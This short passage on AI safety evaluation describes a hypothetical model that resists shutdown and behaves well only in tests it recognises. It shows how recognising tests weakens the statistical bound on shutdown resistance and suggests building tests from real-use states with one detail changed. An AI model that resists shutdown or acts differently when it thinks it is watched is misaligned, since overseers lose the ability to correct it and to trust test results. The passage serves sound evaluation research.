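In the worst case, a model always behaves well in the tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of them and resists shutdown in 1% of all test episodes, it must resist in 10% of the episodes it doesn't recognise. If it never resisted in a thousand episodes, only about a hundred of those would be informative, and the upper bound on the true rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%. Adding more episodes of the same kind would tighten the bound very slowly. Starting from saved states of real use and changing a single detail would help more, because the model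 would have less to recognise.
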